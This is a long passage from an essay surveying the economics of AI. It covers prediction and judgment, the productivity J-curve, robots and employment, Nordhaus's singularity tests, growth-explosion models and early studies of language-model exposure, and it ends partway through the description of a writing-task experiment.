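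Machine learning, in this account, makes prediction cheap. Prediction here means using known information to fill in what is missing, which includes forecasting the future but also judging whether a payment is fraudulent or what disease a scan shows. When the price of prediction falls, firms use more of it and find new uses for it. Substitutes, above all human skill at predicting, lose value, while complements, the things firms use together with prediction, gain value. The book stresses three complements: data, the ability to act on a prediction, and judgment, which here means knowing how much each possible outcome is worth.

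The decision to approve a card payment, one of the book's examples, shows how this works. The figures here are invented. A card company earns $2 when it approves a genuine payment and loses $100 when it approves a fraudulent one. If it declines a genuine payment, the annoyed customer costs it $10 in future business. Declining a fraud costs nothing. If p is the probability of fraud, approval is the better choice when

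2(1 − p) − 100p > −10(1 − p),

so p must be below 12/112, or about 11 percent. A machine can supply p, but someone has to work out what an annoyed customer costs. If the right figure is $40, the cut-off rises to 42/142, or about 30 percent.

Now suppose that 1,000 payments look odd on a given day, and 100 of them are fraudulent:

| Prediction | How it sorts the payments | Best result if an annoyed customer costs $10 | Extra loss from assuming $10 when the true cost is $40 |
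|---|---|---|---|
| None | One group, 10% fraud | −$8,200 | $0 |
| Rough | 500 with 4% fraud, 500 with 16% | −$5,240 | $9,640 |
| Sharp | 850 with 0.6% fraud, 150 with 63% | +$640 | $0 |

Better prediction improves the result by thousands of dollars a day. Without any prediction, the company approves every payment whether an annoyed customer costs it $10 or $40, so judging that cost well earns nothing. With rough prediction, misjudging the cost leads it to decline 500 payments it should have approved. With sharp prediction, the cost again hardly matters, because the right choice for each group is obvious.

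Cheap prediction therefore raises the value of judgment only in some cases. In the abstract of their 2017 paper for NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the three economists wrote that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also wrote that in complex settings, the effect on judgment depends a great deal on whether better prediction lets a firm automate the whole decision. Most people who repeated the book's lesson, that humans should move from prediction to judgment, left out this qualification.

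The other complements have limits too. In the 2019 volume, Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, noted that accuracy improves only with the square root of the amount of data, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve its error. Action mattered most in the book's best-known thought experiment. If Amazon could predict purchases well enough, it could ship goods before customers ordered them and take back whatever they didn't want. It would then need a different business model and many more trucks to collect returns.

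Andrea Prat of Columbia University offered an example in which judgment is hard to obtain. Universities can train an algorithm on past students to predict an applicant's grades. But they don't know how admitting people with high grades affects the university's long-term goals, and they can't learn this from any amount of admissions data. Prat expected better prediction to force university leaders to think harder about those goals.

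### When the machine does the whole task

The definition of prediction was broad from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted driving as predicting the right way to turn the wheel, and songwriting as predicting which notes will be popular. Language models fit the definition literally because they write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, so the three Toronto economists did identify what these systems compute.

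Their advice about complements holds up less well. In the card example, a machine gives a company a probability, and people have already decided what to do with it. A system that drafts a contract, or finds and repairs a fault in a program, makes many small choices about what matters in producing finished work. An agent with access to email or a bank account also carries out those choices. A lawyer sells predictions about what a court will accept, judgment about the client's interests, and drafting, and now competes with one product on all three.

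Machines can also learn judgment, at least in part. Developers train language models on people's ratings of rival answers, which teaches the models to predict what a person would prefer. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in 2018 that a machine could learn to predict human judgment from enough examples, though they expected people to keep the rare and unfamiliar cases. How much judgment remains for people depends on how well the systems generalize, which price theory can't determine. Someone still has to supply information about what people want, but doing so may take far fewer hours than a job does. By 2025 the same three economists had moved on from prediction and were modeling AI as "genius on demand."

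### A second productivity paradox

Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thirty years later the same seemed true of AI. The American productivity slowdown that Gordon had described continued, and productivity growth had also slowed in 28 of 29 other rich countries. Between 2016 and 2017, the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of US productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that this difference would amount to almost $600 billion of GDP by the end of the ten years.

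Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighed four explanations. The simplest was that hopes for AI would prove false, as earlier hopes for technology had. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and Marvin Minsky had predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. The second was mismeasurement, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee had seen in free services. But GDP had also missed benefits from earlier technologies, and four studies using different methods found that mismeasurement could not explain most of the productivity slowdown. The third was that a few firms were capturing the gains and wasting much of them by fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The evidence for such waste was indirect, and Brynjolfsson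 and colleagues doubted that it was large enough to cancel the benefits.

They preferred the remaining explanation, that the gains are delayed. An economy needs time to build up enough of a new technology to matter, and more time to invent the processes, skills and business models that make it useful. On this account the optimists and the statisticians can both be right, because investors expect gains that productivity figures, which measure past performance, don't yet include.

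Part of their case was a statistical test of whether slow growth now predicts slow growth later. They compared American productivity growth over ten-year periods since 1948 with growth in the preceding ten years. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, and past growth explained less than 1 percent of the variation. This is a fair answer to forecasters such as Gordon, who projected recent growth forward, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 50 observations overlap and come from about seven separate decades. It also gives no reason to expect growth to speed up.

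Some economists estimated the productivity gains from particular technologies with simple arithmetic. About 3.5 million Americans drove for a living in private industry in 2016. If self-driving vehicles cut the number needed to 1.5 million, 120 million private workers could produce what 122 million produced before, raising output per worker by 1.7 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Replacing 60 percent of the 2.2 million people in call centers would add about another 1 percent in total. The calculation assumes that displaced workers find other work that is about as productive. If they don't, output per worker rises but the country is no richer. Frank Levy, one of the economists behind the 2003 theory of routine tasks, expected slower change, with the number of long-distance truck drivers still growing slightly until 2024.

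### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that much of the delay consists of investment that nobody records. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it retrains staff, redesigns its work and cleans up its data. These efforts create intangible assets that last for years, as a machine does. In the last wave of computerization, firms spent about ten times as much on these assets as on computers.

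In another invented example, a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys an AI system and sets ten workers to reorganizing the work, so measured output falls to 90. Official productivity drops by 10 percent, although all 100 people are producing something of value. When the reorganization is done, everyone goes back to making goods, output reaches 115, and productivity appears to rise by 28 percent. Part of that rise only reverses the earlier dip, and the rest is the return on an asset that statisticians never counted. Measured productivity first falls below actual productivity and later grows faster than it. Summers suggested comparing this path to a J.

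Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned the idea into a growth model and applied it to American data. When they counted the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software, the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. This estimate covers several decades of computer investment, of which AI was a small part. It also corrects the level of productivity, so it accounts for a slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 only to the extent that the missing investment sped up after 2004.

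Accountants do not record these assets, so the three economists inferred their size from how highly investors value firms that own computer capital. But share prices also reflect monopoly power and investor enthusiasm, and either would make the assets look larger than they are.

A theory that predicts a delay is hard to refute, because each slow year can count as part of the delay. The upward part of the curve had still not appeared in November 2022, when Syverson (2022) returned to the subject in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*. By then the slowdown had lasted more than 15 years, and 27 of 32 OECD countries had grown more slowly after 2004 than before.

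### Robots as a stand-in for AI

Frey and Osborne had based their forecasts on opinions about what machines could do. By 2017 economists could also measure what some machines had done, though these were industrial robots, programmable arms that weld, paint and pack without an operator. The International Federation of Robotics had counted them by industry and country for years, and *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used the counts to estimate the robots' effect on American workers.

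They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots by multiplying the number of robots each industry added per thousand workers by that industry's share of local jobs, then summing across industries. If carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a zone with a fifth of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 2, and a zone with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.1.

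A simple comparison of the two towns could mislead, because American carmakers might buy robots when they are in trouble and would then have cut jobs even without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted adoption in each American industry from adoption in the same industry in five European countries, where robots had spread earlier. They also checked that the exposed zones had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

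Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone lowered the share of its people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. That is about six jobs per robot. Roughly two-thirds of the drop in demand for labor came from shops, builders and other local businesses that lost customers. The rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and higher profits. When they allowed for this with a model of trade between zones, the national effect shrank to 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, or some 400,000 jobs. Imports from China had reduced local employment by about two and a half times as much as robots did.

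The national figure is the less certain one, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged, because the data compare places with each other, and any estimate for the whole country depends on assumptions about how those places interact. The first version of *Robots and Jobs*, circulated in 2017, gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

Critics focused on the car industry, which used 38 percent of the robots. The location of car jobs explains about two-thirds of the variation in exposure between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns in those years could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo responded by estimating the effects of exposure through cars and through other industries separately. Exposure through other industries reduced employment by about as much, but the standard error was nearly three times as large. They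 also got similar results when they excluded Detroit.

Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel also pointed out that zones with similar industries suffer the same shocks, so the 722 zones provide less information than 722 independent observations would. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their margins of error using the critics' method and found little change.

The results also vary by period and country. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the effect on employment was 40 percent smaller and the effect on wages 40 percent larger, perhaps because lower pay had brought some jobs back. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots removed factory jobs in Germany but that growth in services made up for the loss. The evidence for local harm in the United States is strong, but it does not establish that robots reduce total employment everywhere.

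### Displacement against new tasks

Robots are a clear case of displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for this by comparing robots with other equipment. Commuting zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or in capital overall did no worse, and if anything employment there rose. This was the study's important result for economists who had treated all technology as a single force that raises wages.

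In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo put numbers on both sides of the ledger for the whole American economy. They looked at labor's share of income within each industry and removed the part of any change that shifts in wages and prices could explain. They treated a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people. Their estimates give the yearly effect on demand for labor:

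| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

For four decades, the labor demand lost to automation and the demand added by new tasks almost canceled out. Over the next three decades, the losses exceeded the gains by about a third of a percentage point a year, which adds up to around 10 percent of labor demand. The method doesn't observe tasks directly, so if firms gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, it would count the resulting fall in labor's share as displacement. Still, the figures led many economists to ask why the creation of new tasks had slowed, rather than how many jobs machines would destroy.

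### An agenda for the narrow case

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in 2019 that AI had not yet spread far enough to study directly, so researchers had to theorize or use something like robots as a proxy. Manav Raj and Robert Seamans reported in the same volume that no public data existed on how many firms used AI. The choice of proxy affected what economists expected, because robots had hurt machinists, welders and assemblers most, with losses mainly at the bottom and middle of the pay scale. Little in that record suggested that AI would hurt copywriters or programmers.

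Language models arrived about five years into a research agenda that was supposed to last twenty. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who had all written chapters for the 2019 book, described it in their introduction to the 2025 volume as "focusing primarily on narrow AI systems that excelled at specific tasks." That focus was reasonable given the systems on sale in 2017, each of which did a single task, such as labeling photographs or ranking products. But the economists had been invited to consider the next two decades, and deep-learning researchers at the conference had argued that machines might eventually do everything better than people. Patrick Francois, one of the economists who discussed the papers, found their argument compelling.

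## Who modeled machines that could do all human work before 2022?

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for bringing climate change into growth theory, had weighed the same argument two years before the Toronto conference. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), he defined the Singularity as a boundary past which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. He surveyed what computer scientists expected of machines that surpass people at everything, and asked what their forecasts would mean for the economy. He warned economists that the survey was likely to "read like science fiction", and found "remarkably little writing" on the subject in modern macroeconomics.

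The best earlier attempt Nordhaus could find was fifty years old. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that computers would, in his own time, be able to do anything a person could. But Simon expected productivity growth to rise only a little. Nordhaus thought the two forecasts were inconsistent, and he attributed this to Simon's assumption that capital's share of income would stay about constant. Later growth theorists noticed that their equations for producing knowledge give explosive growth if doubling the research effort more than doubles the new knowledge. Empirical economists gave this result little attention, partly because productivity growth had not accelerated.

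Nordhaus (2017) added some recent models of robots in a revised version of his paper, none of which produced a Singularity. In one of them, from 2015, Jeffrey Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda showed that robots can leave young workers and later generations worse off, especially when people save little.

### What cheap computing can and cannot do

Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53 percent a year since 1940. He saw no reason why this alone should speed up growth in the whole economy, because "the economy does not run on bits alone." People also need food, and production also needs workers, energy and materials. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above or below one.

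To show why, he divided the inputs into information capital, K, whose productivity A improves quickly, and everything else, which he called labor, L:

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L,

where α is capital's share of income. With an elasticity below one, α shrinks toward zero and output per person stops growing. With an elasticity above one, α rises toward one, and output becomes proportional to A × K. Leaving out depreciation, growth is then

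growth of output = h + s × Y/K,

where h is the yearly improvement in machines and s is the share of output that people invest. Since Y/K itself now grows at rate h, growth keeps accelerating. Machines make the machines, and each generation is better than the last.

The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check it. He held labor constant, let the productivity of capital rise by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too high to fit on his chart. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, though workers received almost none of the total income.

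The wait is long because, at an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labor's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If capital starts with a third of income, the ratio has to rise eightfold, from 1:2 to 4:1, which requires a 33,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker. With machines improving by 10 percent a year and their number growing by about 5 percent, this would take roughly 70 years.

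### Seven tests for an explosion

Nordhaus then looked for early signs of this path in American data. One test concerned what consumers buy and six concerned production:

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods whose prices fall fastest | Since 1929, it had shifted slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | TFP grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no speedup after 1990 | Negative |
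| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80% around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | Falls of 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
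| Wage growth accelerates | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the Singularity as starting when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. Five of his seven tests were negative, and the two positive ones put that moment about a century or more away. He tentatively concluded that the Singularity was "not near" and invited people who worried about it to repeat the tests as new data arrived.

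The seven results give less evidence than their number suggests, because several of the failures reflect the same slow productivity growth. The positive results are also open to question. Nordhaus noted that some economists attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement.

He also checked whether the statistics were missing a boom in digital services. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5 percent of GDP, and he assumed that statisticians understated productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year. He miscalculated the effect on the whole economy as 0.025 points a year and dismissed it. The correct figure is 2.5 percent of 10, or 0.25 points, which is close to a fifth of average TFP growth. The correction weakens his argument but does not overturn it, because he regarded 10 points as an upper bound.

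In the 2017 version, Nordhaus dropped the tests of wages and capital prices and added one of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which his theory depends on. Existing estimates were close to one and could not be reliably distinguished from it. On this point, he wrote, "the data speak softly if at all." Four of the six production tests in that version were negative or ambiguous. Nordhaus (2021) appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* more than five years after the first version and nearly two years before ChatGPT.

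### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats part of the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six final indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. On July 1, 2026, it rated the evidence for an economic transformation as strong on two of its 12 indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and it reported no decisive sign of one. The three series that both exercises share compare as follows:

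| Series | Nordhaus, data to about 2014 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | No acceleration | Neutral, with no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Rising slowly | Strong, with the earlier rise continuing |
| Information capital | Intellectual property rising, computer equipment falling since 1990 | Strong for software and research; mild for information equipment, whose share is back at its level of the early 2000s |

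The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker can rate a series as strong evidence even if it was already rising before language models existed. For each series, the Lab fits a trend to data ending in 2019, then estimates how unusual today's value would be if the series had stayed at its 2010 level. Both series rated strong had simply kept rising. On productivity, the most important measure, the answer has not changed since 2015. In the tracker's June version, Philip Trammell, who works on it, commented that macroeconomic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

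The Lab also corrected two of Nordhaus's indicators. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could well fall in a growth explosion, as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's own formula implies a falling ratio, since output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises at rate h. He had also written that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but in his model the return on a machine rises with its productivity. The Lab instead treats higher interest rates as a sign of transformation.

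Tests of this kind probably could not catch a sudden change. Nordhaus expected the end of labor income to "flash warning signals" long in advance, and in his simulation it does, because the elasticity stays at 1.25 and capital's share rises slowly for decades. But if a new kind of machine changed the elasticity, past data would give the old value. His own example of an aircraft shows the problem. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none raises output per pilot without limit, and data from the first change would not predict the second.

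Interest rates might give earlier notice, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and demand a higher return when they do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's rating for real interest rates moved from neutral to mild between June and July 2026. But this signal depends on investors seeing the change coming. When the Lab launched its indicators, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "lagging indicators" of AI's effects (Stanford Digital Economy Lab 2026), though most of the Lab's own indicators are lagging.

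People who expected advanced AI sooner had raised similar objections. Commenters in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions. One largely accepted his evidence against an early Singularity, but added that even a Singularity 100 years away would be among the most important facts about the future. Economists who read Nordhaus could take "not near" as a reason to stop thinking about the subject.

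### Steady growth with almost everything automated

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones 2017), a paper for the Toronto conference, gave a further reason to distrust the warning signs. Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with the spinning jenny, so that they could use two centuries of history to constrain their model. They wanted to fix a flaw in an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income, although Kaldor had observed that both were stable.

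Their solution was weak links. They assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, and let β stand for the fraction of tasks that machines do. Then

capital's income / labor's income = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ,

where ρ is negative. Automation raises β and so raises capital's share. But automation also makes goods from machines abundant and cheap, and people do not buy enough more of them to make up for the lower price. As K/L grows, spending shifts toward the tasks people still do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services take up a growing part of the economy.

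The two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and technology improves in no other way, growth settles at a steady rate. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2 percent a year. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the automated fraction of tasks approaches 100 percent while capital's share levels off at around a third. An economist applying Nordhaus's test to capital's share in that economy would wrongly conclude that full automation was far away, even though people had almost no tasks left.

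This balance breaks if automation runs too fast for saving to supply the machines, in which case capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, as tractors did after they replaced plows, either growth or capital's share generally rises over time. Aghion and colleagues could match the recent American combination of a high capital share and slow growth only by alternating 30-year spells of automation with 30-year pauses. They acknowledged that economists did not know enough to say which path automation would take.

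### When machines do the research

They also applied the model to the production of ideas. If machines take over some research tasks only once, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, researchers remain the scarce input. The level of technology then rises but its long-run growth rate does not, except in the special case where new ideas arrive in proportion to the stock of old ones. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and technology can grow steadily even without population growth.

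For complete automation, Aghion and colleagues distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite on any given date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The outcome depends heavily on φ, which is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder.

| What machines do | Condition | Growth |
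|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction of the remaining production tasks each year | Elasticity between tasks below one, no other technical progress, automation not too fast for the saving rate | Steady |
| All production tasks | Technology keeps improving | Type I explosion |
| All research tasks | φ above zero | Type II explosion |
| Part of production and part of research | Elasticity of exactly one, and σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) above one | Type II explosion |

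In the last row, α and β are the fractions of production and research tasks that machines do, and σ measures how strongly new ideas raise output. If α, β and φ are all one half, any σ above one half is enough for an explosion, so with an elasticity of one, an explosion does not require complete automation.

Their published proof of that last case contained an error. Jones has posted an annotated copy of the chapter, in which he thanks Trammell for finding the error and supplying a correct proof. He also links to what he calls an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

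Becoming "infinite in finite time" can still take a long time. In the simplest version of their equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^φ. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and φ is one half, the explosion comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. Growth reaches only 4 percent after 50 years, then 10 percent after 80 and 20 percent after 90. Most of the acceleration falls in the last two decades, so someone watching the statistics would see little to worry about for the first two generations.

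Aghion and colleagues also considered the futurists' scenario, in which a program first improves its own intelligence and then transforms the economy. They found that runaway intelligence produces runaway output only if physical work is inessential or the program can also speed up progress in physical work.

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth," by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives nearly as much space to objections to explosive growth as to examples of it. Machines may never manage some essential task. Ideas may become harder to find, as evidence on research productivity suggests, and a better researcher would not increase the number left to discover. Physical laws may also limit essential processes. Computing speed had risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, but power plants had become only modestly more efficient and economic growth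 had not accelerated. Growth can also taper off if rivals overtake inventions so quickly that nobody earns enough from them to pay for the human part of research.

These objections are strong against a literal infinity but weaker against a few decades of very fast growth, which would also transform the economy. The 2017 paper gave no dates or probabilities for any of its cases, and its stated aim was to help shape a research agenda. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones called it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth, though he still expected weak links to slow the acceleration.

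### Wages when machines replace labor

Nordhaus thought workers would be well paid on the way to a Singularity. In his simulation, people remain slightly different from machines, so their work becomes more valuable as machines become abundant. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reached a harsher result in their paper for the same Toronto conference because they made machines perfect substitutes for people. In their model, a machine worker adds to the labor supply exactly as another person would, and nobody can earn more than the cost of the machine that does the same job.

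Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 67 and owners of capital 33. Its production function is Cobb–Douglas. Machines then double the effective supply of labor while other capital stays fixed. Ignoring the cost of the machines, output rises to 159. The wage falls by about a fifth, so human workers now receive 53, and owners of machines and other capital receive 106. The owners gain 73 and the workers lose 14. Taxing just under a fifth of the owners' gain and giving the revenue to workers would leave everyone better off.

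Korinek and Stiglitz argued that labor-replacing machines create a surplus that can benefit everybody if governments redistribute it cheaply enough, but that workers may lose without redistribution. Over time, investment in other kinds of capital can restore wages. But if land or another fixed resource is scarce, its owners keep much of the gain and wages can stay low. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore favored taxing such resources, and they discussed shorter patents as a way to pass the gains on faster. They ended by speculating that superhuman machines could compete with people for energy and other resources and push human incomes toward subsistence, as population growth did in Thomas Malthus's theory.

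This argument is politically weak because people who own nearly everything may not vote for the tax, and one country's government cannot easily tax machines in another. Nordhaus also wrote that in an explosion, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. He said that whether ordinary people share in it depends on politics, taxes and inheritance, but he did not pursue the question further.

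Trammell and Korinek drew these scattered models together in a survey. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford center that philosophers and economists ran jointly, published the first version in 2020, but the NBER did not circulate the survey until 2023. They sorted the models by what capital can do without people. If machines can produce only goods, including more machines, growth usually rises and the labor share falls. If machines can also produce new knowledge, growth rises further. Trammell and Korinek found that sufficiently advanced AI would probably both raise growth and lower the labor share, but they did not forecast whether or when such AI would arrive.

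### Hanson, the outsider

Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher before becoming an economist at George Mason University, had written such a model much earlier and was far less cautious with it. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 manuscript, he assumed that computers first take the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, then move on to others as they get cheaper. At first, computers make people more productive and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The economy grows at least ten times as fast as before. Hanson's account of machines taking over jobs in order of advantage resembles the task model that mainstream economists adopted about a decade later.

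Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) went into far more detail, describing the cities, working hours and social customs of a world where "ems", software copies of particular human brains, do the work. Ems can run at high speed, and because anyone can copy a good one, competition drives their pay down to the cost of running them. The economy doubles about once a month. Humans no longer work. Those who own shares or land grow rich, and the rest depend on charity or the state.

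Hanson based his forecast of rapid growth on history. The human economy had doubled every few hundred thousand years in the age of hunting, about every thousand years under farming, and about every 15 years since industrialization, so he argued that another jump of similar size would bring a doubling time of weeks or months. His data covered the whole human past, compared with decades for Nordhaus's, but included only two such jumps from which to predict a third. His model of wages has held up better than his growth forecast, since later economists derived much the same pattern from standard assumptions.

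Few mainstream economists engaged with this work. The first version of Nordhaus's survey did not cite Hanson, and the 2017 revision lists his 2001 paper in its references as an "unpublished manuscript."

### Kahneman in Toronto

All these economists assumed that machines could do the work, and left it to computer scientists to say whether they would. At the Toronto conference, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, answered that question most directly. He began by admitting that he had not understood most of the previous day's talks. *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman 2019) is an edited text of his remarks.

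Participants had been asking whether anything would remain that only people could do. Kahneman replied, "I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do." He argued that the brain is a computer made of meat and that there is no magic in it. Deep learning had taken off only eight years before and was already progressing faster than forecast. People had said a machine would need ten years to win at the board game Go, but Kahneman said it took eight months, according to the rough transcript on Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*.

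He also rejected the conference organizers' division of labor, in which machines predict and people judge, because he saw no reason to leave judgment to humans. He argued that human judgment is noisy, since people shown the same case twice often give two different answers. Psychologists had built simple equations that imitate an expert clinician's judgments, and the equations predicted patients' outcomes better than the clinicians did, because an equation gives the same answer every time. In the same way, a program that learned a person's preferences from past choices could choose better than that person does.

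This works best where a person has made many similar choices and wants more of the same. It helps less when the situation is new or when people disagree about what they want, and the organizers expected people to keep those cases. Kahneman went further. Yann LeCun had said that humans would always prefer emotional contact with other humans, but Kahneman thought this was probably wrong. He imagined old people choosing a friendly robot over their own children as a caregiver. He also expected robots to be wiser than people, since he defined wisdom as breadth of view and thought human beings were narrow.

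In the published volume these remarks take up less than three pages, as a comment on a chapter about behavioral economics.

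## How did language models change the study of work?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. It could draft a press release or a piece of computer code in seconds. For two decades, economists had counted such tasks among those that people would continue to do. Within months, they were estimating which jobs the technology could affect and running experiments on people who used it. They were still asking, as they had in 2014, which workers would gain and which would lose, but they got different answers.

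### Which jobs are exposed

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the measure on which much of the later work relies. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They used O\*NET, the database behind Frey and Osborne's estimates, but they rated individual tasks, 19,265 of them, where Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Each task got one of three labels:

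- E0: the model saves little time or makes the work worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone can't, but software that someone could build around the model can.

They then calculated three scores for each occupation, treating E1 and E2 as the shares of its tasks with those labels:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

A hypothetical job with ten equally important tasks, two rated E1, five E2 and three E0, would have an α of 0.2, a β of 0.45 and a ζ of 0.7. More than half of the job would therefore count as exposed only under ζ.

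Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both labeled the tasks. On the middle measure, β, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, and up to 49 percent did once the raters allowed for every plausible tool. A language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks, and one with added software could speed up between 47 and 56 percent.

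Better-paid work was more exposed. O\*NET sorts occupations into five groups by the preparation they require. In the lowest group, where the median worker earned $30,230, nobody worked in an occupation with more than half of its tasks exposed on β. The share was 34.5 percent in the fourth group and 26.5 percent in the highest, where median pay was $80,980. Jobs that rely on writing and programming scored high, while jobs threatened by robots tended to score low.

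Eloundou and colleagues ranked better-paid workers as more exposed, reversing Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking, which had rated them safer. Language models learn from text, and much well-paid work consists of reading and producing it. But the two rankings measure different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over a whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a person using a language model could do the job's tasks in half the time. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether that person would keep the job.

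They also acknowledged weaknesses in their labels. Their raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer on direct exposure for 81 percent of tasks, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Most tasks were not directly exposed, so two raters who mostly answered "no" would often agree even if their ratings were weakly correlated. Barbers came out as fairly exposed because the formula did not weight tasks by their importance to the job.

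### Two experiments with early models

Researchers could more easily test whether language models made people work faster. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it on the second task. The rest signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Professionals in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from.

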